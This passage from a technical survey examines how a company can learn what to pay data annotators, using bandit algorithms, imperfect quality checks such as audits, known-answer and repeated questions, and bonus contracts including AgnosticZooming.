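The benchmark also distorts what the company pays, because the algorithm chooses payments by minimising the same formula. Suppose there are 20 annotators, and the company can pay each of them either $1 or nothing. Each is right 80% of the time when paid and guesses at random when unpaid, and an error costs the company $100. Minimising the benchmark means paying 16 people, but with a majority vote the company would do best to pay seven. Paying 16 instead of seven adds $9 a question in wages and saves $3 a question by avoiding about three errors per hundred questions. The company would lose this net $6 a question even if the algorithm learned the response curves perfectly.

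A company can aim for the true lowest cost if it accepts the slower rate. For any fixed way of combining votes, changing one annotator's accuracy by e changes the error rate by at most e. So the company can use optimistic accuracies to calculate the error rate of the best weighted vote, and choose the payments that minimise this error rate plus λ times the total pay. The derivation for a fixed grid then carries over, except that K estimates contribute to the loss instead of one. If every annotator is right at least half the time, regret against the true lowest cost is of order

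K × (L + λ)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3)

### Paying one annotator per question

Van der Hoeven and colleagues also describe a simpler approach, in which the company pays one annotator per question and accepts their answer. Each combination of an annotator and a pay level is an arm, and an ordinary bandit algorithm can choose among the KN arms. Here the benchmark is the true cost of the best arm. Regret is of order √(KNT) against the best pay level on the grid, up to logarithmic factors, and (KL)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) against the best pay in the whole range.

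The regret bound for finding both the best pay and the best of ten annotators is only about twice the bound for a single annotator, because it grows with the cube root of the number of annotators, and the cube root of 10 is about 2.2. But the company learns about only one annotator per question, whereas it would learn about all of them if it collected every vote. The bandit algorithm also tends to send more and more of the work to one person, who may not have time for it.

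Whether one annotator is enough depends on the cost of an error. In the example with 20 annotators, paying one costs the equivalent of 0.21 errors per question, while paying seven and taking a majority vote costs the equivalent of 0.10.

### The simulations

Van der Hoeven and colleagues tested LCB-GAPTRON on simulated annotators with two kinds of response curve. In one, accuracy equalled pay in dollars, which ranged from $0.50 to $1. In the other, accuracy followed an S-shaped logistic function, rising from 50% for no pay to between 73% and almost 100% at $1, depending on the annotator. They averaged each result over 20 runs and compared LCB-GAPTRON with LCB, the bandit algorithm that pays one annotator per question.

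Choosing the payments exactly was the slowest step. An exhaustive search checks N^K combinations for every question, which is 3,125 for five annotators and five pay levels and ten billion for ten of each. The researchers tried two shortcuts. SELFISH sets each person's pay as if there were no other annotators. LOCAL adjusts one person's pay at a time while holding the others fixed.

| Annotators (K) | Pay levels (N) | Questions (T) | λ | Result |
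|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.01 | Exhaustive search, SELFISH and LOCAL nearly identical, all better than LCB |
| 10 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01 | LCB eventually catches up with SELFISH and LOCAL |
| 10 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.001 | SELFISH and LOCAL better than LCB |
| 20 | 50 | 100,000 | 0.01 | SELFISH and LOCAL better than LCB |

The first row covers both kinds of curve, and the other rows cover only the logistic curve. Further simulations, with up to 100 pay levels, gave similar results.

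The researchers explain that LCB catches up because it pays only one annotator per question. The benchmark probably contributes too, since it undervalues excellent annotators. If flawless votes cost $0.50 each and λ is 0.01, minimising the benchmark means buying nine per question. When λ is 0.001, wages matter less, so buying too many votes does less harm. With 20 annotators and 50 pay levels, LCB has 1,000 arms to try, one question at a time.

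SELFISH may do worse than LOCAL in other settings. In the example with 20 annotators who each charge $1, SELFISH would pay all 20 because each is worth a dollar alone, while LOCAL would choose the same 16 as an exact search.

The company doesn't need an exhaustive search if the pay levels are equally spaced. For any given total payment, it wants the largest possible sum of (P − ½)². It can find this by considering the annotators one at a time and keeping only the best way to reach each total so far. This takes about K²N² steps, or 10,000 for ten annotators and ten pay levels.

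The simulations show that LCB-GAPTRON can beat an algorithm that never combines votes, but not how much of the gain came from tuning pay, because they didn't include a company that paid everyone the same fixed rate and took a weighted vote. The simulated annotators also fit the model exactly, with independent mistakes and response curves that never changed.

### Open questions and later work

Van der Hoeven and colleagues ask whether a fast algorithm could have a similar guarantee. The step-by-step method for equally spaced pay levels appears to make this possible, since the theorem uses such a grid and the search was the slow part. They also ask whether the factor of K² could be smaller, and whether regret would grow more slowly if each response curve were a logistic function with two unknown parameters. Other possible extensions are to let accuracy depend on the question and to allow for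 strategic annotators, such as the experts described in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024), who choose their reports to improve their future reputation.

Their conjecture that √T is the best possible rate can't hold against their own benchmark when the number of annotators is fixed and the horizon is long enough. Φ never falls below exp(−K/2), and a weighted vote with accurate weights makes at most half as many errors as Φ allows. A company could explore a fine grid, settle on good payments and then gain on the benchmark with every further question, so its regret would eventually be negative.

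Two later papers study a related problem with a stricter benchmark. In *Online Linear Regression with Paid Stochastic Features*, Merlis, Jang and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) consider a learner who predicts a number from noisy measurements and can pay to reduce the noise. Their benchmark is the actual expected cost of the best payment and linear prediction rule. The best achievable regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, if the learner knows how noise depends on pay, and of order T^(2/3) if not.

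Knowing how noise depends on pay helps because the learner can then use results from one pay level to evaluate another. The equivalent for annotators would be knowing how much worse their labels get when pay falls. For example, if a pay cut flipped one in six labels at random, the company could do the same to the labels it already had to simulate the cheaper ones. An annotator's accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%. But a company trying to learn the response curve doesn't know how pay affects label quality.

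Merlis and colleagues prove the lower bound for unknown noise in much the same way as the one for a single annotator, by adding a small dip to an otherwise flat cost curve. The benchmark has no slack to offset the regret from missing the dip.

In *Beyond Second-Order Information*, Kim, Yun and Jang (2026) find the same two rates when the learner predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If the learner knows how lower pay adds noise, it can start at the highest pay level, simulate all the lower ones by adding noise, and drop the levels that look too costly. When the noise is unknown, their lower bound of order T^(2/3) holds even with a single measurement.

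In both papers, the learner makes one payment per round that affects all the measurements. Merlis and colleagues leave open how to pay for each measurement separately or buy the same measurement from several sources, which is closer to paying a team of annotators.

*Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) studies a problem in which each language model has a known, fixed price, so the company doesn't have to learn how a model's accuracy depends on pay. For each item, the paper's algorithm, CaMVo, looks for the cheapest group of models whose estimated confidence meets a target set by the user, then combines their votes. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it was more accurate than a vote of all the models and cost about 40% less. On film reviews, it halved the cost and lost 0.17% in accuracy. CaMVo doesn't need true labels, because it treats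 the combined vote as the correct answer when it updates each model's record.

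## Measuring accuracy when there is no true label

The regret bounds so far assume that the company can tell whether a label is right. With preference labels, it can only compare the annotator's answer with a reference label, which is itself an opinion. Random mistakes in the reference slow learning by an easily calculated factor. Mistakes that the annotator shares are worse because they can lead the company to the wrong pay rate, no matter how many labels it collects.

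### Why there is no answer key

Two people can read the same pair of answers carefully and choose differently, for example because one wants detail and the other finds it tedious. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts comparing work from their own occupations agreed with each other 71% of the time. Agreement was close to 80% among annotators in *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters who compared replies in dementia-care conversations had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

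Some published figures are much higher, partly because of filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.89 for a dataset of about 40,000 pairs. They collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. Filtering can create agreement out of nothing. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three of them always agree. (Wang and colleagues used a six-point scale, which weakens the effect.)

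The company also can't judge annotators by how well the finished model performs. Liu and colleagues point out that training combines each person's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data, and that the results arrive late and in dozens of metrics. Suppose an annotator supplies 1,000 of 100,000 labels, and a raise lifts their accuracy from 80% to 90%. The dataset's error rate falls by 0.1 percentage points, which any evaluation of the model is unlikely to detect.

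The company can still define a correct label as the answer most careful people would choose. Some of a careful annotator's honest choices then count as errors.

### From attention to agreement

Liu and colleagues' attention model, in which an annotator either judges a pair carefully or guesses, shows how much each kind of check reveals. Let η (eta) be the probability of a careful judgement. (An earlier example called it q, which from here on is the share of labels that the company checks.)

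The company can't observe η, but it can count how often the annotator's labels match a reference label. Suppose a share u of careful people prefer answer A, so that a careful annotator chooses it with probability u, and an expert chooses A with probability v. The annotator and the expert then agree with probability

1/2 + 2η(u − 1/2)(v − 1/2)

Averaged over all pairs, this is

(1 + aη)/2

where a is the average of 4(u − 1/2)(v − 1/2). Liu and colleagues write c for this number, but here c is pay. If a is 1, a careful annotator always matches the expert. If a is 0, even a careful annotator matches the expert only half the time, and the audit reveals nothing about attention.

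Other kinds of check fit the same formula with a different a:

- For a question with a known answer that a share m of careful people would give, a = 2m − 1.
- For a repeated question, a = 1 − δ. Here δ (delta) is the probability that a careful annotator's second answer is effectively random.
- For a comparison with a colleague, a is the colleague's own attention times the average of 4(u − 1/2)².

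The error in the estimate of η after n checks is of order 1/(a√n), so the number of checks needed for a given error quadruples when a is halved. The table shows how many checks it takes to distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with about a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. It assumes that careful people split 80 to 20 on ordinary pairs and that 95% of them agree on the known-answer questions.

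| Reference | a | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who always sides with the majority | 0.60 | 80% | 74% | 530 |
| Expert as divided as other careful people | 0.36 | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |
| Known-answer question | 0.90 | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| Repeat, δ = 0.02 | 0.98 | 99% | 89% | 50 |
| Repeat, δ = 0.64 | 0.36 | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |
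| Colleague who is careful 80% of the time | 0.29 | 64% | 62% | 3,000 |

### Expert audits

Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to audit even if the company used the best possible test and knew how many people prefer each answer. On three of four preference datasets, reducing the combined risk of failing a careful annotator and passing a careless one to a reasonable level takes roughly 100 to 500 labels. On the fourth, where most pairs have a clear winner, far fewer are enough.

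The researchers had to estimate how divided people are on each pair. They used reward models for two datasets, human ratings for a third, and GPT-4's ratings for a fourth. They calibrated the reward models against existing labels. If some of those labels were careless, the pairs seem more evenly split than they are, and the sample sizes are too large.

To judge the accuracy of an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that wants weekly results still needs an expert to recheck a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues remark that the company could then simply hire the experts to do the labelling, though someone would have to assess their accuracy too. Tuning pay requires even more rechecking, because the company needs an accuracy estimate at every pay level it tries.

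Experts can also disagree in ways that more auditing won't fix. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-generated answers to mental health questions on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 usually considered the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The researchers used interviews to trace the differences to clinical philosophy. One psychiatrist put safety first, while another cared most about keeping the person engaged. An annotator's measured accuracy would therefore depend on which psychiatrist did the audit.

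A language model is a much cheaper auditor. In the dementia-care study, a model's labels matched the majority of human raters on 81% of pairs. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

### Questions with known answers

A company can mix in pairs whose answer it already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for choosing them. Almost all careful people should agree on the answer, and the question should look like the rest of the work so that annotators treat it the same way.

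They find such questions in bulk by taking the pairs on which a reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50–50. Experts can then remove doubtful ones. On most of the six datasets they examined, the most confident 10% of the reward model's predictions matched the human label more than 90% of the time.

The researchers tested the second criterion with 90 annotators recruited online. Some of the check questions were realistic pairs, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they compared people who answered every check correctly with people who missed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on the remaining questions differed more when the checks were realistic. An explicit instruction is easy to spot, so people can pass while skimming everything else.

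Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to about a hundred questions, because annotators can more easily game a system with very few. The company shouldn't expect perfect scores. If 95% of careful people give the known answer to each question, a careful annotator gets 20 out of 20 only 36% of the time.

Extra attention raises accuracy more on clear pairs than on close ones, so these questions exaggerate the benefit of higher pay. If most pairs in the actual work split careful people 80 to 20, a company that relied directly on scores from the 95–5 questions would overestimate that benefit by half. In the running example, it would pay $0.50 instead of $0.37. It can avoid this error by using the scores to estimate η, then calculating the accuracy that η implies for ordinary pairs.

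Using a reward model to choose the questions can also carry over the model's biases. If the model favours long answers, the longer answer will be correct on most of the chosen questions, and an annotator who always picks it will score well. The company should therefore include pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

### Repeated questions

Liu and colleagues prefer to show each annotator some pairs twice and count how often the annotator gives the same answer both times. This method doesn't require an expert, and honest differences of opinion between people don't affect it. Under the paper's assumptions, it outperforms auditing by the widest margin on the dataset with the most close calls.

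The advantage depends on careful people rarely changing their minds. Liu and colleagues set δ to 0.02 in their main calculations and tried values up to 0.20, but recent evidence suggests it can be much higher. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants compared the same answers again after three days. They favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when their original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. If everyone was careful both times, δ was 0.64, and a repeated question was no more informative than an audit by a divided expert.

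The true value is probably lower, because the researchers counted it as a change if someone who had preferred one answer later rated the two about the same, and some participants may have been careless. Repeating a question after ten minutes would produce more agreement, but some of that agreement would come from people remembering what they clicked.

The formula also assumes that an annotator who was careful the first time is careful the second time. If attention varies independently between the two occasions, both answers are careful with probability η², and agreement is (1 + (1 − δ)η²)/2. An annotator who is careful 80% of the time would appear careful only 64% of the time.

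A more serious problem is that careless people don't always answer at random. Someone who always chooses the longer answer will make the same choice whenever a pair is repeated, and so will pass the repetition check perfectly without reading either answer. Swapping the positions of the two answers catches people who always click on the left, but not people who always choose the longer answer. This shortcut is also tempting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the impression that longer answers are more helpful among the common sources of error in preference data.

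If higher pay persuaded such an annotator to read carefully, their agreement with themselves might fall from 100% to 68%. An algorithm that treated agreement as accuracy would then cut their pay.

Annotators can also be consistent because they have misunderstood the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". They also found that inconsistent annotators add more than random noise. When they removed the most inconsistent people from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Selecting annotators for consistency can therefore change which preferences the data records.

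*From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports that a language model that scored sections of research articles twice agreed with itself more closely than human annotators did, but warns that this doesn't make the model more accurate. An annotator who secretly passed the work to a chatbot would probably do well on repeated questions.

### Agreement with colleagues

If several people label each pair anyway, comparing their answers costs nothing extra. But as the table shows, one other annotator's answer is a weak check, and it gets weaker if that annotator is careless too. Annotators with unusual tastes also score badly even when they work carefully.

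High agreement may mean very little when nearly all the answers are the same. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero. Someone who accepted everything without reading would have agreed just as often. Preference pairs are less prone to this problem if the company randomises which answer comes first.

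Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use the crowd's preferences in a different way. They generate the two answers with different models, one usually better than the other, and count how often each person chooses the better model. If careful people prefer it with probability μ (mu), a person with attention η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

This leaves an ambiguity, because a fully attentive person with μ = 0.6 and a mostly careless one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2 both choose the better model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ separately from a few tens of expert labels. But if μ is 0.6, 50 labels give a standard error of 0.07, which is large when μ is only 0.10 above one half.

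If a company compares the same person's work at two pay rates on similar pairs, μ is the same at both rates. The company can then tell, without knowing μ, whether attention rose by a quarter or doubled. It still needs μ to work out how many errors the raise prevented and whether preventing them was worth the money.

Comparing annotators' labels with their colleagues' is also unlikely to reveal chatbot use. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people had classified texts. Language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, whether human agreement on the task was low or fairly high.

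### How imperfect checks slow the learning

Suppose a company uses a grid of N pay levels for one annotator and checks a random share q of the labels. The reference is right with probability r, and for now its mistakes are independent of the annotator's. An annotator with accuracy p agrees with the reference when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

A = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = 1 − r + (2r − 1)p

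If the company knows r, it can recover the annotator's accuracy:

p = (A − 1 + r)/(2r − 1)

Dividing by 2r − 1 magnifies any error in the measured agreement. After n labels at a pay level, the company also has only about qn checks. The confidence radius is therefore

√(2 log T / (q(2r − 1)²n))

So n labels are worth only q(2r − 1)² × n perfectly checked ones. The loss from learning, ignoring constants, becomes

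√(NT log T / (q(2r − 1)²))

while the loss from the grid is still (L + λ)T/N. Balancing the two again shows that the best number of pay levels shrinks, and the regret bound grows, by a factor of

(q(2r − 1)²)^(−1/3)

If the company checks 5% of labels and the reference is right 80% of the time, this is 0.018^(−1/3), or about 3.8. Regret still grows as T^(2/3), but a million labels give only as much information as about 18,000 perfectly checked ones. With 10,000 labels, the best grid for the running example shrinks from about six pay levels to fewer than two, too few to compare.

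An r of 0.8 is realistic for subjective work. If two experts are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, they agree on 68% of pairs. By the same calculation, the 71% agreement in *GDPval* corresponds to an r of about 0.82.

The company can learn more from cheap checks on every label than from more accurate checks on a few. A language model that is right 80% of the time and checks every label gives a factor of only 1.4, while an expert who is right 95% of the time but checks 5% of labels gives a factor of 2.9. This comparison holds only if the model's mistakes are independent of the annotator's.

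The correction for r matters because random mistakes by the reference make the benefit of higher pay look smaller than it is. When r is 0.8, agreement rises by only 0.6 points for each point of accuracy. In the running example, a company that treated agreement as accuracy would pay $0.20 instead of $0.37 and lose about five cents a label.

### When the reference makes the same mistakes

The independence assumption is that, at every pay level, the annotator is as accurate on pairs where the reference is wrong as on the others. This is unlikely to hold if the same pairs are difficult or misleading for both.

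Suppose a raise improves the annotator's accuracy, and a share s of the improvement comes on pairs where the reference is wrong. On those pairs, every newly correct label is a new disagreement. Agreement therefore rises by only 1 − 2s times the true improvement. After the company corrects for r, it sees the true improvement multiplied by

(1 − 2s)/(2r − 1)

If mistakes are independent, s equals 1 − r and the multiplier is 1. Otherwise, the company misjudges the value of a raise, and extra checks increase its confidence in the wrong estimate without correcting it.

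Suppose the reference always picks the longer answer, so it is wrong on the 20% of pairs where the shorter one is better. An unpaid annotator often uses the same shortcut and is right on 30% of those pairs and 67.5% of the others, or 60% overall, as in the running example. As pay rises, accuracy approaches 82.5% on the first group and about 92% on the second. About 35% of the improvement then comes on pairs where the reference is wrong, so the multiplier is 0.3/0.6, or one half.

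The company sees only half the benefit of each raise and settles on $0.14 instead of $0.37. It loses about 10 cents on every label, or roughly $100,000 over a million labels. If more than half of the improvement came on misleading pairs, raises would appear to make the work worse, and the algorithm would set pay to zero.

The bias can also go the other way. Experts make most of their mistakes on close calls, where extra attention improves the annotator's accuracy only a little. Suppose half the pairs split careful people 95 to 5, the other half split them 60 to 40, and the expert answers like a randomly chosen careful person. Then only 11% of the improvement from greater attention is on pairs where the expert is wrong, compared with 22.5% if mistakes were independent. By assuming independence, the company overestimates the benefit of higher pay by about 40% and pays too much.

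A reference that overstates accuracy by the same amount at every pay level doesn't change which level is cheapest, so the company needs to know whether the bias changes with pay. It can estimate the benefit of the same raise with two very different references, such as a language model and a small expert audit. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one reference is misleading, but matching estimates don't rule out a bias that both share.

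### The price of checking

The factor of 3.8 doesn't include the cost of the checks. In *GDPval*, experts took over an hour on average for each comparison. Ordinary preference pairs are quicker, but if a company always checks 5% of its labels, the cost of checking still grows in proportion to T, so its regret is linear once that cost is included. To keep regret sublinear, the company has to check a smaller share of labels as the project grows.

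Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, study a learner that must pay a known price each time it observes a reward. If each observation costs as much as x errors, no algorithm can guarantee that its total loss over T rounds will grow more slowly than x^(1/3) × T^(2/3). This holds even with only a few arms, where regret would grow only as √T if observations were free.

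Their simplest method, Fixed-N, runs an ordinary bandit algorithm with checks on the first n labels, then continues without buying any more. Suppose the algorithm's regret after n checked labels is at most B√n, and its average loss doesn't get worse once the checks stop. The total loss, including the checks, is then at most

xn + BT/√n

which is smallest when n = (BT/(2x))^(2/3).

Suppose a company needs a million labels, has five pay levels to choose from, and can check labels against a reference that is always right. Each check costs $2, equivalent to 0.6 errors at λ = 0.3. If B is about √5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the company should buy about 15,000 checks, enough for 1.5% of its labels. Spread over all the labels, the checks cost three cents per label, and learning costs up to six cents more. That is worthwhile if the company now pays $1, which loses it 35 cents per label,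 but not if it pays $0.50, which loses it only two cents.

Tucker and colleagues also give an algorithm, Worth-it-Width, that uses the results so far to decide when to stop buying checks. If two pay levels differ by Δ in cost, distinguishing them takes a number of checks proportional to 1/Δ², while choosing the wrong one costs at most TΔ. When Δ is small enough, risking the wrong choice is cheaper than buying the checks. In the same example, with a 5% allowed chance of failure, the algorithm stops once no other level could save more than about 15 cents per label. It never resumes, because without checks it gets no new information.

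Costly checks also change how fine the grid should be. With n perfect checks, the best grid has an average loss of order ((L + λ)/n)^(1/3), up to logarithms. Including the price of the checks, the total is

T((L + λ)/n)^(1/3) + xn

The best n is of order T^(3/4), and the total loss is of order ((L + λ)x)^(1/4) × T^(3/4). The hidden-dip argument gives the same exponent, so no algorithm can achieve a smaller one in the worst case. When pay is tuned over a continuous range, the loss therefore grows as T^(3/4) if checks cost money, instead of T^(2/3).

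If the reference is right only with probability r, x becomes x/(2r − 1)², because the company needs more checks to learn the same amount. A reference that is right 95% of the time is therefore worth up to 2.25 times the price of one that is right 80% of the time, if each reference's mistakes are independent of the annotator's.

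## Paying by measured quality instead of a flat rate

A company that already pays for quality checks can also use them to set each annotator's pay. In the standard economic model, it must do this to get careful work, because flat pay gives a self-interested annotator no reason to take care. Quality-based contracts are harder to tune than flat rates, since one more cent can switch an annotator from guessing to working carefully. But a company can still learn a pass-or-fail bonus with regret that grows no faster than T^(2/3), the same rate as for flat pay.

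### Why flat pay doesn't buy effort

Suppose an annotator can either judge a pair carefully, which takes effort they value at 18 cents, or guess, which takes no effort. They could earn 20 cents elsewhere in the same time. A careful label is right 80% of the time and a guess 50% of the time. As in the running example, an error costs the company $3.33.

The company sees the label but not the effort behind it. Economists assume that the annotator chooses the level of effort that maximizes expected pay minus the cost of effort, which is called the annotator's best response. The annotator will accept the job only if it is at least as good as the alternative, a requirement called the participation condition.

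Under flat pay of c dollars, a careful annotator is left with c − 0.18 and a guesser with c, so guessing is more profitable at every pay rate. Raising pay from 20 cents to a dollar makes annotators more willing to accept the work but no more careful once they have it, so the company still pays for random labels.

Now suppose the company pays b dollars only if the label matches a reference that is always right. A careful annotator expects 0.8b − 0.18 and a guesser expects 0.5b, so care is worthwhile when

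0.3b ≥ 0.18

or when b is at least $0.60. Average pay is then 48 cents. Including errors, a label costs the company $1.15, compared with $1.67 for a coin toss.

If the company could see effort, it would pay only 38 cents for a careful label, enough to cover the effort and the forgone 20 cents. It pays ten cents more because a guesser also passes half the checks. It could recover the ten cents by charging annotators ten cents per label and keeping the bonus at 60 cents, but they would then owe money whenever they failed a check. The limited liability condition in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) rules this out by requiring every payment to be zero or more.

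Better checks make contracts cheaper. The table assumes that an annotator who is indifferent between care and guessing takes care.

| Check | Careful annotator passes | Guesser passes | Smallest bonus that buys care | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a known answer | 95% | 50% | $0.40 | $0.38 |
| Ordinary pair, reference always right | 80% | 50% | $0.60 | $0.48 |
| Ordinary pair, reference right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | $1.00 | $0.68 |

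The company doesn't have to check every label. If it checks one in 20 at random and pays 20 times the bonus for each checked label that passes, expected pay is unchanged, as long as annotators can't tell which labels will be checked. In *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, Ho and colleagues suggest that a company could hand out questions in batches that include a few with known answers, and base pay on those.

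Real people are less calculating than the workers in this model, and the proofreaders did better work for an unconditional extra dollar. If accuracy rises with flat pay, it must be for reasons outside the model, such as fear of rejection, and a company that tunes a flat rate is relying on those reasons.

### How one cent can change the work

In the example with a reliable reference, the annotator refuses the job if the bonus is below $0.40. Between $0.40 and $0.60 they accept it and guess, and at $0.60 or more they work carefully. A label costs the company $1.96 on average when the bonus is $0.59, and $1.15 when it is $0.60. Raising the bonus by one cent therefore lowers the average cost by 81 cents, which is too steep a change for any reasonable Lipschitz constant.

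When there is only one bonus, raising it never makes the annotator less careful. A company that tests a grid of bonuses therefore loses little by rounding up to the next bonus on the grid, as it did with reservation wages.

Rounding up can fail when pay depends on three or more outcomes. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which a worker has three options:

- Doing nothing costs the worker nothing and produces nothing of value.
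- A moderate effort costs $1 and produces a result worth either $1 or $7 to the company, with equal probability.
- A big effort costs $2 and produces the $7 result five times out of six, and the $1 result otherwise.

The best contract pays $3 for the $7 result and nothing for the others. The worker is then equally well off with a moderate or a big effort and, by assumption, chooses the one that is better for the company. The company makes an average profit of $3.50.

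If the company now adds one cent for the $1 result, the worker gains less by getting the best result instead of the middling one. A moderate effort becomes slightly more attractive than a big one, so the worker switches, and the company's profit falls to about $2.50.

A contract can therefore be almost identical to the best one yet earn far less. Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* that this is why a uniform grid of payments has no general guarantee.

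### Paying a fixed share of the value

A linear contract pays the worker a fixed share of the result's value, so the company has only one number to learn. If a failed label is worth nothing, a linear contract pays a bonus only when the label passes. Dütting and colleagues note that with two outcomes the best contract is always linear.

With more outcomes, a linear contract may cost the company some profit. In the example with three effort levels, the worker does nothing if the share is below 25%, makes a moderate effort if it is between 25% and 50%, and makes a big effort from 50%. As the share rises from 25% towards 50%, average profit falls from $3 to $2, then jumps back to $3 at 50%. The best contract earns $3.50, more than any linear contract.

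These jumps are all upwards, because a larger share never leads a worker to choose less valuable work, so the rounding-up argument works here too. If values are scaled from 0 to 1, using a grid of K shares loses at most about 1/K per round. Regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, without assuming smoothness. Zhu and colleagues prove this rate for any number of outcomes, even infinitely many, and no algorithm can improve the exponent.

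Zhu and colleagues also extend the idea to nonlinear contracts. If the company moves every payment the same fraction of the way towards what that outcome is worth, its profit falls by at most twice the largest change in any payment. A small step in another direction can make profit collapse. They therefore cover the space of contracts with narrow cones that point towards these values, and obtain a regret bound of order T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)) for contracts with m outcomes, up to logarithmic factors. For two outcomes, that is T^(4/5).

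The problem is difficult partly because each offer shows how someone responds to only one contract. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, considers a company that can calculate how each person in a sample would respond to every possible share. To estimate the profit from all shares to within ε, with a probability δ of failure, the company needs a sample of order log(1/δ)/ε², the same order as for a single share. The proof isn't designed to give practical sample sizes, though, and requires about 1.5 million people for an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure.

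### AgnosticZooming

The zooming algorithm needs a Lipschitz constant to bound how much nearby options can differ. Ho and colleagues designed AgnosticZooming for contracts, where no such constant is available, so it estimates the differences from the offers it makes.

The algorithm describes each contract by its increments, the extra pay for each step up in quality. For example, a contract that pays 10 cents for a label that fails the check and 70 cents for one that passes has increments of 10 and 60 cents. With two increments, every contract is a point in a square. The algorithm divides this square into smaller squares, called cells.

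Increments are useful because raising them never lowers the average quality of the work or the average payment, as long as more effort makes better results more likely. The extra cent in the last example doesn't contradict this, because it raised the increment for the middling result but lowered the increment for the best one.

In each cell, the algorithm offers only two contracts, the one with the lowest increments and the one with the highest. Let V⁻ and P⁻ be the average value and payment under the lowest, and V⁺ and P⁺ under the highest. Every other contract in the cell has a value between V⁻ and V⁺ and a payment between P⁻ and P⁺. The profits from any two contracts in the cell therefore differ by at most

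(V⁺ − V⁻) + (P⁺ − P⁻)

Ho and colleagues call this the virtual width.

Suppose the company pays nothing for failed labels and the annotator starts working carefully at a bonus of $0.60. In the cell of bonuses from $0.50 to $0.75, the annotator guesses at the bottom and works carefully at the top. The value of a label rises by $1.00 and the average payment rises from 25 to 60 cents, so the virtual width, which adds the two increases, is $1.35. From $0.75 to $1, the annotator is always careful and only the payment changes, so the width is 20 cents. The company can therefore tell that something important happens between $0.50 and $0.75 without having tried $0.60.

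In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It chooses the cell with the highest index, which is the average profit so far, plus the estimated width, plus 5r.
2. It offers one of that cell's two contracts at random.
3. If the estimated width is now greater than 5r, it splits the cell in half along each dimension.

Here r is a confidence radius, √(16 log T / n) after n offers in the cell. The index is an optimistic estimate of the best profit available in the cell. A cell splits once r is small compared with the possible variation inside it. This takes a number of offers proportional to 1/width², so the cell containing the jump splits after about 1/45 as many offers as its neighbour. The algorithm works with a list of candidate contracts chosen in advance, and a cell with only one candidate has a simpler index and never splits.

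The regret depends on the width dimension d, which plays the part of the zooming dimension. At each scale ε, it describes how many cells have a virtual width of at least about ε and contain a contract within ε of the best. If that number is at most a constant times ε^(−d), regret against the best candidate is of order

T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × log T

Ho and colleagues work out d for workers who choose between high and low effort, where low-quality work is worth nothing, so any base pay for it is wasted. Profit is a smooth, curved function of the bonus because workers' effort costs vary. The nearly optimal contracts have a bonus within about √ε of the best and base pay within about ε of zero, so about 1/√ε cells of side ε cover them. This gives d = 1/2 and regret of order T^(3/5). A uniform grid over the same contracts can't guarantee better than T^(3/4), because most of its trials go to contracts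 with wasteful base pay.

The constants in the proof are too conservative for practical use. With a horizon of 10,000 and values scaled from 0 to 1, a cell of width 0.5 would need nearly 15,000 offers before it split. In their simulations, Ho and colleagues replaced the logarithmic terms with small constants. They simulated three markets and ran each algorithm 100 times. Workers' effort costs varied widely in one market, took two values in another, and were all the same in the third.

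After 5,000 rounds, AgnosticZooming did at least as well as two standard bandit algorithms on a fixed grid, in every market and at every grid spacing tested. Its advantage was largest when the candidate contracts were close together. A fixed grid did about as well when its spacing suited the horizon, but a company may not know the right spacing in advance.

The algorithm can also enforce a minimum wage by considering only contracts that pay at least that much for any completed task. Its guarantee covers only the contracts on the candidate list, and Ho and colleagues could bound the loss from leaving others off only in simple cases.

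### Coordinates without jumps

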